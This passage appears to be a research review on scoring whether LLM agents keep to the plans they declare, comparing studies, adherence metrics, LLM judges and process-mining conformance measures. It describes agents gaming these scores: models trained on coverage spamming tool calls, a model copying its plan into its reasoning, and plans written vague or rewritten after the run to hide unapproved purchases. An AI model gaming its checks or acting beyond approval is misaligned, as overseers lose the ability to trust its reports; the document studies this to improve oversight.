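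Devstral-small kept testing before patching. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that agents replace a poor order of steps with one that works better for them, but an agent acting out of habit would also test first.

On SWE-bench Pro, which is harder and less likely to overlap with the models' training data, compliance was 13% lower on average. The DeepSeek models spent much of their effort repeatedly navigating and patching without reaching validation. The comparison covers only 31 issues, and we can't tell how much of the drop comes from difficulty rather than unfamiliarity.

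### Separating plan-following from habit

The runs without a plan help show how much of an agent's compliance is habit. In those runs, Devstral-small still mostly navigated, reproduced, patched and validated in that order, while the DeepSeek models usually just navigated and patched. Devstral-small's high compliance is therefore weak evidence that it was following the plan. A DeepSeek model that added a validation phase when given the plan may well have been following it.

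An evaluator could measure the plan's effect by scoring runs without the plan against the standard plan, then subtracting that score from the score with the plan. For example, one agent might score 0.63 without the plan and 0.83 with it because it adds validation, while another scores 0.92 both times. The second agent has higher compliance, but the plan changed only the first agent's score.

The second agent may still follow plans. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) tested agents on customer-service and office tasks where the agent could look up either of two pieces of information first. In the retail tasks, the model GPT-5.6 Luna looked up item A first in 90.9% of runs when the plan put A first and in 84.9% when there was no plan, a difference of only 6 percentage points. But when the plan put B first, the model started with A in only 0.3% of runs. The model was following the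 plan closely in both cases, and the plan that put A first happened to match what it would usually have done anyway.

The no-plan baseline can also depend on trivial details such as list order. In a separate test on 20 retail tasks, the same model with no plan chose the account record at the top of the list 96.7% of the time. When Li and colleagues reversed the list, it chose that same record, now at the bottom, 0% of the time. Changing the plan's priority had an effect of 100 percentage points with either list, so the model's response to instructions was much more stable than its default behaviour.

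An evaluator therefore needs at least one plan that differs from what the agent would do anyway. The coding study has two, and they give mixed evidence about whether Devstral-small follows its plan. It kept its usual order when the plan reversed two phases, but it reproduced bugs less consistently when the plan left reproduction out than when it had no plan. The difference from Luna's behaviour may be due more to the task than the model, since choosing which record to read first is easier than changing a whole way of working.

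### Whether following instructions helps

Other studies have also found that agents can follow instructions without achieving more. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, changed prompts to encourage or discourage new test files. GPT-5.2 normally wrote them for only 2.4% of issues. When the prompt asked for them, it wrote them for another 93.2%, but it still fixed 359 of 500 issues, gaining 27 fixes and losing 27 others.

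When the prompt told Kimi K2 Thinking not to write test files, it stopped writing them on 68% of issues. It fixed 13 fewer issues but used 49% fewer input tokens. The drop in fixes could be due to chance, though the data are also compatible with a real drop of up to 6.4 percentage points. Chen and colleagues ran each prompt only once per issue, and some of the runs they compared used different versions of the software.

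If GPT-5.2 did no testing beyond those files, most of its original runs would score at most 0.63 for compliance with the standard plan, despite a success rate of 71.8%. But it may have run quick checks without saving them as test files, which would raise those scores.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested instruction files that developers keep with their code for agents to read. Four coding agents generally followed the instructions, explored more widely and ran more tests. Their costs rose, but their success rates did not change significantly. In 1,080 complete runs on customer-service and office tasks, Li and colleagues also found no clear overall benefit from telling the agent what to look up first. Compared with giving no plan, results ranged from a loss of 19.4 percentage points to a gain of 8.3.

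These studies tested narrower instructions than a complete plan for fixing a bug, so they don't contradict the finding that the standard plan helped. But they suggest that rewarding compliance for its own sake is risky. Liu and colleagues recommend treating compliance as a signal about the process rather than a goal to maximise, partly because agents sometimes adapt a plan productively.

A developer could use that signal while the agent is still working. In a 2025 paper, Liu and colleagues tested a monitor that warns the agent when it departs from the plan and can block it from submitting a patch it has not validated. On issues where earlier runs had shown problems, the monitor improved success rates by 6.9% to 23.5%, depending on the model. It also warned agents about loops and failed edits, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from checking the plan.

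## Scoring agents against plans they wrote themselves

The coding agent's plan had the same four phases for every bug, so one set of rules could label every run. An agent that writes its own plan produces a different list of steps for each task, in ordinary sentences, and may rewrite it during the run. The evaluator has to decide which calls carry out a step such as "find the mug", and which version of the plan to score against. Oota and colleagues faced both problems when they tested whether agents carry out the plans they declare. They found that agents often don't, but their figures depend heavily on how they matched and counted the steps.

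### Three ways to run the same agent

The study used three language models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) and four benchmarks: household tasks in ALFWorld, web tasks in Mind2Web and WebArena, and bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified. Each model worked under three conditions:

1. No plan. The agent runs in a ReAct loop, in which the model takes one action and reads the result before choosing the next.
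2. A plan as context. The model first writes a plan, which then goes into the prompt of the same ReAct loop.
3. A plan with a matching executor. The model chooses a type of plan, and software passes the task to a program built to run that type.

There are four types of plan. A predefined plan is a fixed list of steps. The agent runs a sequential plan one step at a time and can rewrite the remaining steps after each result. A hierarchical plan splits the task into subgoals and then into smaller steps for separate workers. A search plan has up to four alternatives. The agent tries each one from a fresh start, and then a judge picks the best attempt.

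On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 completed 44.0% of tasks without a plan and 48.0% with one in its context. With the executors, its success rate ranged from 55.6% (predefined) to 91.8% (search). Extra attempts explain only part of the search result, because giving the ReAct agent three attempts and the same judge raised its success rate to 52.6%.

The executors do not strictly enforce plans. On ALFWorld, the prompts for three of the four describe each step as a "HINT" and tell the agent to ignore it if the task needs something else. The software controls the order of the steps it hands out, but the agent still chooses the actions. Oota and colleagues treat the order as preserved by design and did not check these runs against the plan. Their results therefore show that the executors help agents succeed, but not that the agents' actions match their plans more closely.

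### Matching sentences to actions

For the second condition, a rule-based program called the verifier compares the plan with the run:

1. It removes any text that doesn't describe an action.
2. It applies rules written for each benchmark to decide which actions fit each remaining step, based on the step's purpose and its target.
3. It passes the run if every step it can score has a match in the planned order. Other actions may come in between.

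This is the in-order rule, applied to sentences. In one of the paper's examples, the agent has to clean a mug and put it in a coffee machine:

| Step in the plan | Matching action in the run |
|---|---|
| Go to countertop | go to countertop 2 |
| Take mug from countertop | take mug 1 from countertop 2 |
| Go to sink | go to sinkbasin 1 |
| Clean mug | clean mug 1 with sinkbasin 1 |
| Go to coffeemachine | go to coffeemachine 1 |
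| Put mug in coffeemachine | move mug 1 to coffeemachine 1 |

The rules have to match "sinkbasin" to "sink" and accept "move" for "put" where it means the same thing. The agent also visited another countertop first, which the verifier allows as an extra action.

The verifier matches attempted actions to the plan and leaves their results to a separate check, so an agent could pass the verifier by trying every step in order and failing at each one. In a second example, the agent planned to carry two pillows to a sofa, one after the other. Its log contains "take pillow 2" twice, presumably because the first attempt failed while it was still holding pillow 1.

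The pillow plan also begins with "look around and identify the location of a pillow", which matches none of the listed actions. The verifier can drop such a step because it is impossible to score. It might also drop "compare the fares and choose the cheapest" from a travel agent's plan, although the user probably cares about that step.

The rule works worst for plans that include alternatives. In another example, the agent planned to look for a tomato in the fridge or on the countertop. It opened the fridge, then took a tomato from the countertop. A rule that requires every step would fail this agent for not taking a tomato from the fridge as well. Oota and colleagues warn that results for search plans cannot be compared directly with the others.

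### How often agents kept to their plans

The table shows the percentage of runs that passed the verifier when the plan was only in the agent's context. Each range covers the three models.

| Benchmark | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 21.5–27.4 | 36.5–49.6 | 4.8–21.4 | 0.0–1.2 |
| Mind2Web | 28.2–44.6 | 24.8–39.2 | 13.4–31.2 | 8.6–12.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12.1–25.4 | 13.3–25.6 | 4.1–15.5 | 5.6–21.2 |
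| WebArena | 42.2–67.9 | 59.1–68.7 | 39.7–64.1 | 18.4–52.3 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22–45% for the first three benchmarks, but Gemma passed only 12.1% of the time on SWE-bench. The WebArena figures are less certain because the main text gives 65.6–69.1% and describes much shorter plans than the table does.

Longer plans would fail more often even if agents followed each step just as reliably. If an agent follows each step with independent probability q, it follows a whole plan of m steps with probability qᵐ. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 followed 39.2% of plans with four or five steps, so q is about 0.81. The formula predicts about 26% for six or seven steps and 15% for eight to ten. The actual rates were 31.2% and 10.0%, so the all-or-nothing rule accounts for most of the decline.

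On ALFWorld, Gemma fell from 49.6% to 4.8% between the first two length groups. The same formula predicts a fall to about 36%, so something else must be contributing. Possible reasons are the limit of 24 actions per task and the tendency of long plans to be hierarchical. Gemma's hierarchical plans averaged ten steps, and it kept to 0.8% of them, compared with 49.4% of its sequential plans, which averaged about four steps.

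Some of the failures may also be legitimate revisions. An agent that declares a sequential plan is saying that it may change the remaining steps, but the verifier checks it against the original list. DeepSeek-V4 chose sequential plans for most ALFWorld tasks and followed 30.5% of those plans.

Keeping a plan was neither necessary nor sufficient for success. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 completed 48.0% of tasks but, according to the verifier, kept only 27.4% of its plans, so at least a fifth of its runs succeeded without keeping the plan. On Mind2Web, it kept 44.6% of its plans but completed only 3.8% of tasks, so at least nine in ten of the runs that kept the plan failed.

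### People often disagree about whether an agent followed its plan

To check the verifier, two people independently judged 100 ALFWorld runs. They agreed on 71, and their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.35. The verifier's kappa was 0.31 with one person and 0.34 with the other.

A kappa of 0.35 is low. Given how often each person said yes, they would have agreed on about 55 of the 100 runs by chance. Agreement on the coding agent's phases was almost perfect, but deciding whether one call edits a file is much easier.

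The verifier agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other, but this is weak evidence that it is right. People disagreed about 29 of the 100 runs, so those runs had no agreed answer for it to match. An agent reported to have kept 27% of its plans could score quite differently under another reasonable reading of "kept".

Oota and colleagues also infer that the verifier has no systematic bias. The kappas don't establish this, because a verifier stricter than both people could have similar kappas. Knowing what share of runs each person passed would help. The check also covered only ALFWorld, so the separate rules for websites and code remain untested.

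Clearer instructions might raise the agreement. Before anyone labels a run, the evaluator could decide whether a failed attempt counts, whether one action can satisfy two steps, and whether the agent may skip a step that turns out unnecessary. People who disagree about the pillow run may have seen the same actions and answered these questions differently.

### How revising a plan can produce a perfect score

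For the runs with matching executors, Oota and colleagues report adherence, the fraction of planned steps that the agent completed within its limit. Order doesn't matter. The results for DeepSeek-V4 on ALFWorld were:

| Executor | Steps planned | Steps completed | Adherence | Plans completed in full | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predefined | 5.9 | 5.2 | 0.871 | 58.7% | 55.6% |
| Sequential | 4.1 | 4.1 | 1.000 | 100% | 63.3% |
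| Hierarchical | 13.1 | 10.4 | 0.812 | 37.1% | 84.0% |
| Search | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0.996 | 98.5% | 91.8% |

The sequential executor completed every plan but failed more than a third of the tasks. The hierarchical executor left most plans unfinished but completed 84.0% of the tasks. At least 47% of its runs must have succeeded without finishing the plan.

The sequential executor's perfect score probably comes from the way it revises the plan. After each step, it can continue, rewrite the remaining steps or finish. Suppose the agent has completed c steps and the latest version of its plan has u steps left. Then:

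adherence to the latest plan = c / (c + u)

If the agent stops with nothing left on its list, u is 0 and the score is 1, whatever c is. It can empty the list by doing the steps or by deleting them. The study's language-model judge of adherence is likewise instructed to use the active plan and not to penalise a valid revision.

In the travel example, an agent that deletes the policy check and then searches, books and sends the receipt scores 3/3 against its latest plan and 3/4 against the original. An agent that checks the policy, then deletes the last two steps and stops, scores 2/2 against its latest plan. The score would be the same whether the agent had a good reason to stop or had given up.

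Revising a plan doesn't guarantee a perfect score, because the agent can reach its action limit before it finishes the planned steps. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4's sequential adherence was 0.800. On SWE-bench it was 1.000 again, but the paper marks that result with a caveat it doesn't explain.

Other executors count different things as steps. Search planned 3.3 "steps" per task, the same as its average number of alternative plans, so its score of 0.996 apparently means it tried nearly every alternative. In a hierarchical plan, each of the smallest steps counts. These scores aren't directly comparable because they are fractions of different units.

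On SWE-bench, Qwen's four executors even had opposite rankings for adherence and success:

| Executor | Adherence | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 0.271 | 33.0% |
| Predefined | 0.311 | 30.3% |
| Search | 0.777 | 29.6% |
| Sequential | 1.000 | 23.9% |

This doesn't show that following a plan does harm, since the executors differ in many other ways. Some steps may also have been impossible, because the study blocked agents from running tests. The prompts for the predefined and sequential planners included this restriction, but those for the hierarchical planner did not. One of the hierarchical planner's plans includes running the full test suite, yet the executor given that plan fixed the bug in both of its attempts, while none of the other three executors did so reliably.

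An evaluator can show the effect of revision by reporting adherence to both the original plan and the latest one, along with the number of revisions. If a person approved the original, the evaluator should also report whether anyone approved the changes. A large gap between the two scores identifies runs worth reading, though it doesn't prove that the agent did something wrong.

### The Agent GPA judge

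A language model can read a plan without special rules for sinks and mugs. Jia and colleagues use one in Agent GPA, short for Goal-Plan-Action, which has separate judges for different kinds of failure. The plan-adherence judge finds the plan and any revisions in the log, compares each stretch of the run with the plan in force at the time, and gives a score from 0 to 3:

- 3: the agent completed every step correctly. It explained any departure, which had to result from something external and unforeseen.
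- 1 or 2: the agent followed most steps, and its departures were minor and plausible.
- 0: the agent skipped, reordered or replaced several steps without a meaningful explanation.

In one example, an agent planned to locate a climate report with its search agent. Instead, it tried to open a file whose name it had made up. The judge should mark this as a departure from the plan because the agent never searched.

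An automatically optimised version of the judge's prompt distinguishes two kinds of missing tool call. In a substitution, the plan names one tool and the agent uses another for the same step, such as a web search in place of an archive lookup. In an omission, the agent uses no tool for the step. Neither counts as a completed step, because the prompt requires the exact tool named in the plan. This requirement is reasonable if a user approved that tool for privacy reasons, but harsh if the web search found the same page the archive lookup would have.

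The prompt also requires the judge to check that the agent really called the tool. An agent may print "search for the report" without running a search, or write that it verified a fact when the log contains no verification.

Jia and colleagues tested the original judge, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, on 59 logs from a research agent. People had marked 281 errors in these logs, 65 of which concerned plan adherence. The judge caught 58 of those 65 (a recall of 0.892), and 58 of its 111 flags were correct (a precision of 0.523).

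They suggest that precision is understated because the judges also flagged real errors that people had missed. But the published accuracy of 0.787 matches a count over the 281 marked errors alone, in which the 53 incorrect flags were errors that people had assigned to other categories, such as poor tool choice. If so, the precision measures how well the judge sorts errors into categories, not how often it objects to a step that was fine.

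The judge's scores agreed well with human scores, with a kappa of 0.77. The verifier's kappa was much lower, at 0.31 to 0.34, but the two studies used different agents, scales and instructions, and the research agent labelled its plans clearly. Somebody would have to test a judge and a rule on the same runs to find out whether the judge is better.

Revision affects this judge too, because the research agent writes a new plan after at most four tool calls. The judge therefore never compares the later part of a long run with the first plan. Agent GPA partly makes up for this with a plan-quality judge that checks whether each revision had a good reason. But that judge was less reliable, with a recall of 0.714 on only 14 errors, and it was the least consistent of the six judges when they scored the same logs repeatedly.

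### What a judge and a sequence rule each miss

The table shows how the seven travel runs score under the verifier's rule, the fraction of steps completed and the Agent GPA rubric. Each run is scored against the original plan, assuming the agent gave no reason for departing from it.

| Run | Calls | In-order verifier | Steps completed | Agent GPA rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra call | S C X B R | Pass | 1.00 | Could be 3 |
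| Skipped call | S B R | Fail | 0.75 | Below 3 |
| Swapped calls | S B C R | Fail | 1.00 | Below 3 |
| Repeated call | S C B B R | Pass | 1.00 | Could be 3 |
| Changed argument | S C B R | Depends on the matching rules | 0.75 if the date counts | Below 3 |
| Substituted call | S C H R | Fail | 0.75 | Below 3 |
| Early stop | S C | Fail | 0.50 | Below 3 |

The seat upgrade and the double booking could get full marks from all three methods. The rubric covers whether the agent completed, skipped, reordered or changed the planned steps, but doesn't clearly penalise added ones. A judge might mark them down anyway, but an evaluator who wants to catch unapproved purchases should list them in the rubric.

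A judge can take the agent's reasons into account. If the airline's booking tool was down and the agent held a seat while it waited, the verifier would still fail the run, whereas the judge could accept the explanation. But the agent writes that explanation, so it could say the policy check was unnecessary, and a judge that didn't look at the earlier results might believe it.

Judges can also catch errors that simple rules miss. *trajectory-judge* (2026) compared ways to detect faults in agents' runs. A rule-based checker found none of the runs with a wrong tool, a judge that looked only at the outcome found 34%, and judges that examined each step found all of them. A rule that compares the run with the plan should do better than that checker when the plan names the right tool, as it does for the run that holds a seat.

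Results in deployed systems may be much worse. *Catching One in Five* (2026) compares language-model judges with human reviewers of a production transaction agent, and its title suggests that the judges caught about a fifth of the defects. The paper separates defects within a single turn from those that depend on earlier turns. A second booking is of the latter kind, because the call looks correct unless the judge takes the first one into account, though a rule that counts bookings would catch it.

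A judge can also score the same log differently each time. Over five rounds of scoring, the plan-adherence judge had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83, where 1 means identical scores. That is fairly consistent, but a run near the pass mark could still pass in one round and fail in the next.

An evaluator could use a language model to interpret the plan and a rule to score the run. Before the agent acts, the model would translate each sentence of the plan into a tool call with the arguments that matter, and the user would approve both the plan and the translation. The rule could then check the order of the calls, the number of bookings and the date. The agent's actions couldn't affect how the model interpreted the plan, because the translation would be finished before the run began. Steps such as "choose the cheapest flight" would still need a judge, or a separate check against the search results.

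## What each metric rewards and hides when the agent writes the reference

Any of the metrics can score a run against a declared plan once someone has translated the plan into tool calls. The table shows the results for the seven travel runs, based only on tool names.

| Metric | Extra call (S C X B R) | Skipped call (S B R) | Swapped calls (S B C R) | Repeated call (S C B B R) | Changed argument (S C B R) | Substituted call (S C H R) | Early stop (S C) |
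|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| In-order match | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Unordered match | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Subset match | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Superset match | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Coverage | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
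| Precision | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Jaccard overlap | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| F1 from longest common subsequence | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Prefix (Earth-Agent) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Repaired prefix | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Stepwise adherence (Xu) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
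| Edit distance, longer-length score | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Edit distance, CORE's formula | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Phase score | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| DTW distance (0 is best) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

If the dates count too, the booking for 13 May gets the same result as the seat hold in every row.

Every graded score except precision ranks the agent that bought two tickets above the one that skipped the policy check. Exact match and the edit-distance scores penalize all six runs whose tool names differ from those in the plan.

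These scores are calculated the same way no matter who wrote the reference plan. If a tester wrote it, an agent can raise its score only by changing its run, but an agent that wrote its own plan can change the plan instead.

### Doing what it said and saying what it did

When the agent declares the plan used as the reference, superset match and coverage measure whether the planned steps appear in the run. In-order match belongs with them because it allows any number of extra calls. Subset match and precision measure whether the calls the agent made were in its plan. Exact and unordered match check both directions.

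Only the second direction exposes undisclosed actions. An agent could carry out all four steps of the travel plan and then forward the user's passport details to a stranger, and its coverage would still be 1.

Existing measures of plan adherence mostly check whether the agent carried out its planned steps. Oota and colleagues use a verifier that allows extra actions, and they instruct the language-model judge not to penalize these unless they replace a planned step or prevent its completion. Jia and colleagues' Agent GPA framework has a separate efficiency judge that looks for superfluous calls regardless of the plan. That judge would probably flag a redundant weather check, but it could miss an undisclosed seat upgrade, which takes one call and does what the agent intended.

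Ignoring extra calls is reasonable for a researcher who wants to know why agents fail at household tasks, where looking in another cupboard does no harm. But it is a serious gap if the plan is meant to tell a person what the agent will do.

### Four plans that raise the score of the same run

Suppose the agent has six tools (the plan's four, plus the seat upgrade and the seat hold) and makes the calls S C X B R. The table shows how this run scores against the approved plan and four other plans the agent could have written.

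| Plan | In-order match | Subset match | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved plan: S C B R | Pass | Fail | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| One step: S | Pass | Fail | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Every tool: S C X B H R | Fail | Pass | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Vague: "look things up, then arrange the trip" | Pass | Pass | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rewritten after the run: S C X B R | Pass | Pass | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The one-step plan passes in-order and superset match on all seven test runs because each includes a flight search. An agent with this plan could do almost anything after searching and still pass both. Precision is low, however, because four of the five calls are missing from the plan.

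The plan that lists every tool has the opposite effect. Six of the seven runs pass subset match against it, and the double booking would pass too if the plan listed each tool twice. Coverage falls slightly because the agent never uses the seat hold, but the F1 score rises from 0.89 to 0.91. This trick depends on having few tools. With the 104 tools in Earth-Bench, the F1 score for these five calls would be about 0.09.

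A vague plan can score well in both directions if the matching rule lets one step cover several calls. Here, the flight search and the policy check count as looking things up, and everything else counts as arranging the trip. Six of the seven runs would then get a phase score of 1, and only the run that stopped early would score lower. Strict one-to-one matching would limit the benefit of a vague plan, but it would also penalise an honest agent whose single step needed several calls.

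A plan can also be too vague to score. If Oota and colleagues' verifier can't score any step of a plan, it excludes the run and reports it separately. The average adherence therefore leaves out the runs whose plans committed the agent to the least.

An agent that rewrites its plan to match the run gets a perfect result in every row of the opening table, including exact match. No metric that takes only the final plan and the run as inputs can detect the rewrite, because the two sequences are identical.

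### The flower model in process mining

Process mining researchers have dealt with similar problems for years. They call comparing a log with a model "conformance checking". *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025) explains that the output shows where each case departed from the model and gives a "fitness" score for how well it conformed.

*Federated Conformance Checking* (Rafiei, Pourbafrani and van der Aalst, 2025) gives the example of a manufacturer that creates a purchase order, sends it, receives the goods and the invoice in either order, and then pays. In one of the three logged cases, the manufacturer paid half an hour before the goods arrived. Moving the payment to its proper place takes one deletion and one insertion. The worst case, where nothing matched, would take five deletions and five insertions, or ten edits in total. The fitness is therefore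 1 − 2/10, or 0.8.

When a plan permits only one sequence, this calculation gives the same result as Pydantic's in_order score. If the run has n calls, the plan has m, and their longest common subsequence has L, the analyst makes n − L deletions and m − L insertions. Dividing the total number of edits by n + m and subtracting the result from 1 gives 2L/(n + m).

Fitness alone doesn't show whether the model is any good. Syring, Tax and van der Aalst (2019), in *Evaluating Conformance Measures in Process Mining using Conformance Propositions*, use two simple measures for a whole log:

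- fitness = distinct logged runs that the model permits / all distinct logged runs
- precision = distinct logged runs that the model permits / all runs that the model permits

Fitness in process mining checks what happened against the model, much as precision and subset match check an agent's tool calls against the reference. Process mining also has a metric called precision, but it checks the model against what happened, so it corresponds to coverage for tool calls. The parallel is loose because a process model can require steps, and a run that omits a required step doesn't fit.

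The best-known bad model is the "flower model", which allows any activity at any time. *Conformance checking* (2020), a literature review, uses it as an example of a model that is too general. The table gives the two measures for the seven travel runs, again by tool name. The flower model used here allows at most five calls, to keep the number of possible runs finite.

| Model | Runs permitted | Fitness | Precision |
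|---|---|---|---|
| The approved plan, S C B R | 1 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Flower model: one to five calls to any of the six tools | 9,330 | 1.00 | 0.0008 |
| A list of the seven runs that occurred | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The flower model fits every run, including the double booking and the one that skips the policy check, but gives the user no information about what the agent will do. Syring and colleagues take as a basic principle that extending a model to permit more behaviour can never lower its fitness. An agent judged on fitness alone would therefore never lower its score by adding "or anything else that seems useful" to its plan. According to the literature review, fitness is the most used measure in practice.

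The last row corresponds to a plan rewritten after the run. It scores perfectly on both measures, so process-mining researchers add a third criterion, generalisation, meaning whether a model also permits reasonable behaviour that hasn't been logged yet. Syring and colleagues report that the field has no agreed definition of it. The approved plan gets a perfect 1 for precision although it fits only one run in seven, and they mark the principle behind that result as debatable. They also cite an earlier study in which no existing precision measure met all five basic requirements.

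Someone evaluating an agent can require it to declare its plan before it acts. An analyst who derives a process model from a log lacks this advantage, because the model has to come after the log.

### Accident, training and intent

An agent can score higher on adherence because its plan is easy to follow, even if it didn't write the plan for that reason. On the web tasks in Mind2Web, Oota and colleagues' agents followed 62–73% of plans with fewer than four steps, but only 4–11% of plans with more than ten. They did not train the models to score well on adherence, so short plans most likely did better because they had fewer steps to miss. Agents that revised their plans as they went had perfect adherence, which is probably a similar side effect.

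Training on a score has stronger effects. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to use chemistry tools, with a gold trajectory for each question. When the reward was coverage alone, the model averaged 18.33 calls per question, compared with 3.15 in the gold trajectories, and about half of the model's calls were repeats. Coverage reached 98% while precision fell to 20%, and in 97% of attempts the model used up its allowance of calls without answering. When the reward also included precision, the model made about 3.1 calls per question and never used up its allowance.

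*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) explains that if extra calls have no penalty, each one is another chance to match a required step. Rewarding only precision instead discourages tool calls. In *ASTRA* (2026), a model trained that way took far fewer turns as a result, while a combined reward avoided both extremes.

In these experiments the model couldn't edit the reference, so it changed its calls. A model rewarded for matching its own plan could more easily shorten the plan. If it matched each step at DeepSeek-V4's Mind2Web rate of about 0.81, it would match every step of a five-step plan about 35% of the time, compared with 81% for a one-step plan. Training could therefore favour shorter plans even if the model never became better at following them, though none of these papers tests this prediction.

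The closest evidence comes from Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Plan Before Search*. They trained search agents to break a question into sub-questions before searching, then rewarded them for reasoning that shared words with the matching sub-question. The model began to copy its plan word for word into its reasoning, and around step 90 its training score fell from 0.6 to 0.1. Qian and colleagues prevented this by giving the full reward for any overlap above 0.25, so copying more earned the model nothing extra.

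That experiment concerned written reasoning, not tool calls, and the model changed its reasoning to fit the plan instead of the reverse. It still shows that a model that writes both texts can make them match without doing better work. The capped reward was still useful, since removing it altogether lowered the same model's average accuracy on multi-step questions by 1.7 percentage points.

*RUBAS* (2026) addresses a related shortcut, in which a model might omit its reasoning to satisfy the safety constraints. Its reward for safe behaviour includes a penalty of 0.6 if the model leaves its final reasoning empty. A reward for keeping to a plan may likewise need a penalty for declaring too little in it.

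Training on compliance can work well when someone other than the agent controls the reference. Elkoussy and Perez trained a model with fixed rules and gold trajectories, so it couldn't gain anything by weakening the rules. The model improved even on types of procedure it had not seen in training, where accuracy rose by 38 percentage points and compliance by 17.5.

None of these studies reports an agent deliberately writing a vague plan to hide what it would do. An evaluator could look for this by telling the agent in half of the runs that someone will score how closely it follows its plan, and checking whether its plans are shorter or vaguer in those runs. A difference wouldn't prove that the agent meant to deceive, because it might have taken the warning as a request for caution, but a vague plan is a problem for the person approving it either way.

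### When a departure from the plan is right

An agent that never departs from its plan can't respond to what it learns. If the policy check shows that the trip needs a manager's approval, following the plan means breaking the rules. Schwanen and van der Aalst (2026) note in *Computational Complexity of Alignments* that departures from a business process can reveal violations or inefficiencies, but also better practices that its designers didn't think of.

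The quality of the initial plan also seems to predict the agent's success poorly. Oota and colleagues had a language model score each plan from 0 to 3 without seeing the run. On ALFWorld, this score's correlation with success ranged from −0.06 to 0.18. DeepSeek-V4's plans averaged 2.84 when the plan was only in its context, yet it completed only 48% of the tasks. Most plans scored highly, which makes a strong correlation harder to find, but a high score evidently didn't mean that a plan would work. This is a reason to let agents revise their plans.

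The case for strictness is that the agent should do only what the user agreed to. A user who approved a £300 flight did not approve a £60 upgrade, even if the agent had a good reason to buy it. The agent may also be wrong about its reason, and the approval was meant to let a person judge that. If the agent can act differently whenever it learns something new, the approval protects the user very little.

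These arguments conflict less than they seem to. New information can justify changing the plan, but it doesn't extend the user's approval to the new steps. Whether the agent should stop and ask depends mainly on how easily it could undo the action and how much harm a delay would do. Holding a seat while asking the manager is easy to defend because the hold is free and keeps the user's options open, whereas buying a non-refundable upgrade without asking is much harder to defend.

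Elkoussy and Perez's tests suggest that a warning can work better than rigid enforcement. In one setting, their software blocked any call that broke a rule and warned the agent, but allowed the call if the agent repeated it. Agents rarely did so. Compliance improved for five of the seven models, although two strong models did slightly worse. A stricter setting, which ended the run after three violations of the same rule, was the worst for four of the models because they had no chance to recover.

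Those tests used arithmetic tools and rules derived from gold trajectories. If the agent declared a plan, the software could pause it before any call missing from the plan and require it to add the call first. The software could let a harmless lookup proceed immediately but send a purchase to the user for approval, so the agent could adapt without interrupting the user for every small change.

### Choosing which version of the plan to score

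To score a plan that changes, the evaluator needs a record of when it changed. The software that runs the agent should save each version with a timestamp, where the agent can't alter it. A call then counts as declared only if a saved version listed it before the agent made it, so rewriting the plan after the run can't change which calls count.

Scoring against both the first plan and the plan in force at each call shows whether the agent disclosed a change. Suppose two agents both make the calls S C X B R. One adds the upgrade to its plan just before buying it, and the other never mentions it. Both have a precision of 0.80 against the first plan. Against the plan in force, the agent that declared the upgrade scores 1 and the other stays at 0.80.

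An agent that declares an upgrade one second before buying it hasn't given the user time to object, so the evaluator should also score the run against the last version of the plan that a person approved. If nobody approved the change, both agents score 0.80 again. Coverage should also be checked against the approved plan, because an agent can revise its plan by deleting steps.

Reporting both directions separately is more useful than combining them. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) compares plans written by language models with plans written by people, and reports both the share of human steps missing from the model's plan and the share of the model's steps with no human counterpart. It also counts human steps that the model split into several smaller ones. An evaluator comparing runs with plans could use the same category when one planned step, such as a booking, takes separate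 calls to choose a seat, enter a name and pay. But the evaluator would need to list the calls that a booking can include, or the agent could pass off an upgrade as part of the booking.

Weighting calls by their consequences, as with edit distance, would also make precision more informative. Suppose bookings and upgrades have a weight of 5 and all other calls have a weight of 1. The run with the seat upgrade and the run with the double booking then each have a precision of 8/13, or 0.62, while a run with an extra weather check has 8/9, or 0.89. Without weights, all three have a precision of 0.80.

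The same weights would make coverage worse, because the policy check only looks something up, so skipping it would lower the score by 1/8 instead of 1/4. Process mining offers a solution, which is to set separate penalties for activities that the model doesn't permit and for missing activities. As Rafiei and colleagues point out, skipping a payment may be more serious than sending too many letters. For the travel plan, the evaluator could give the policy check a weight of 5 in coverage but leave it at 1 in precision. Skipping the check would then lower coverage to 7/12, or 0.58. The evaluator should fix these weights before the run, since they can change the result considerably.

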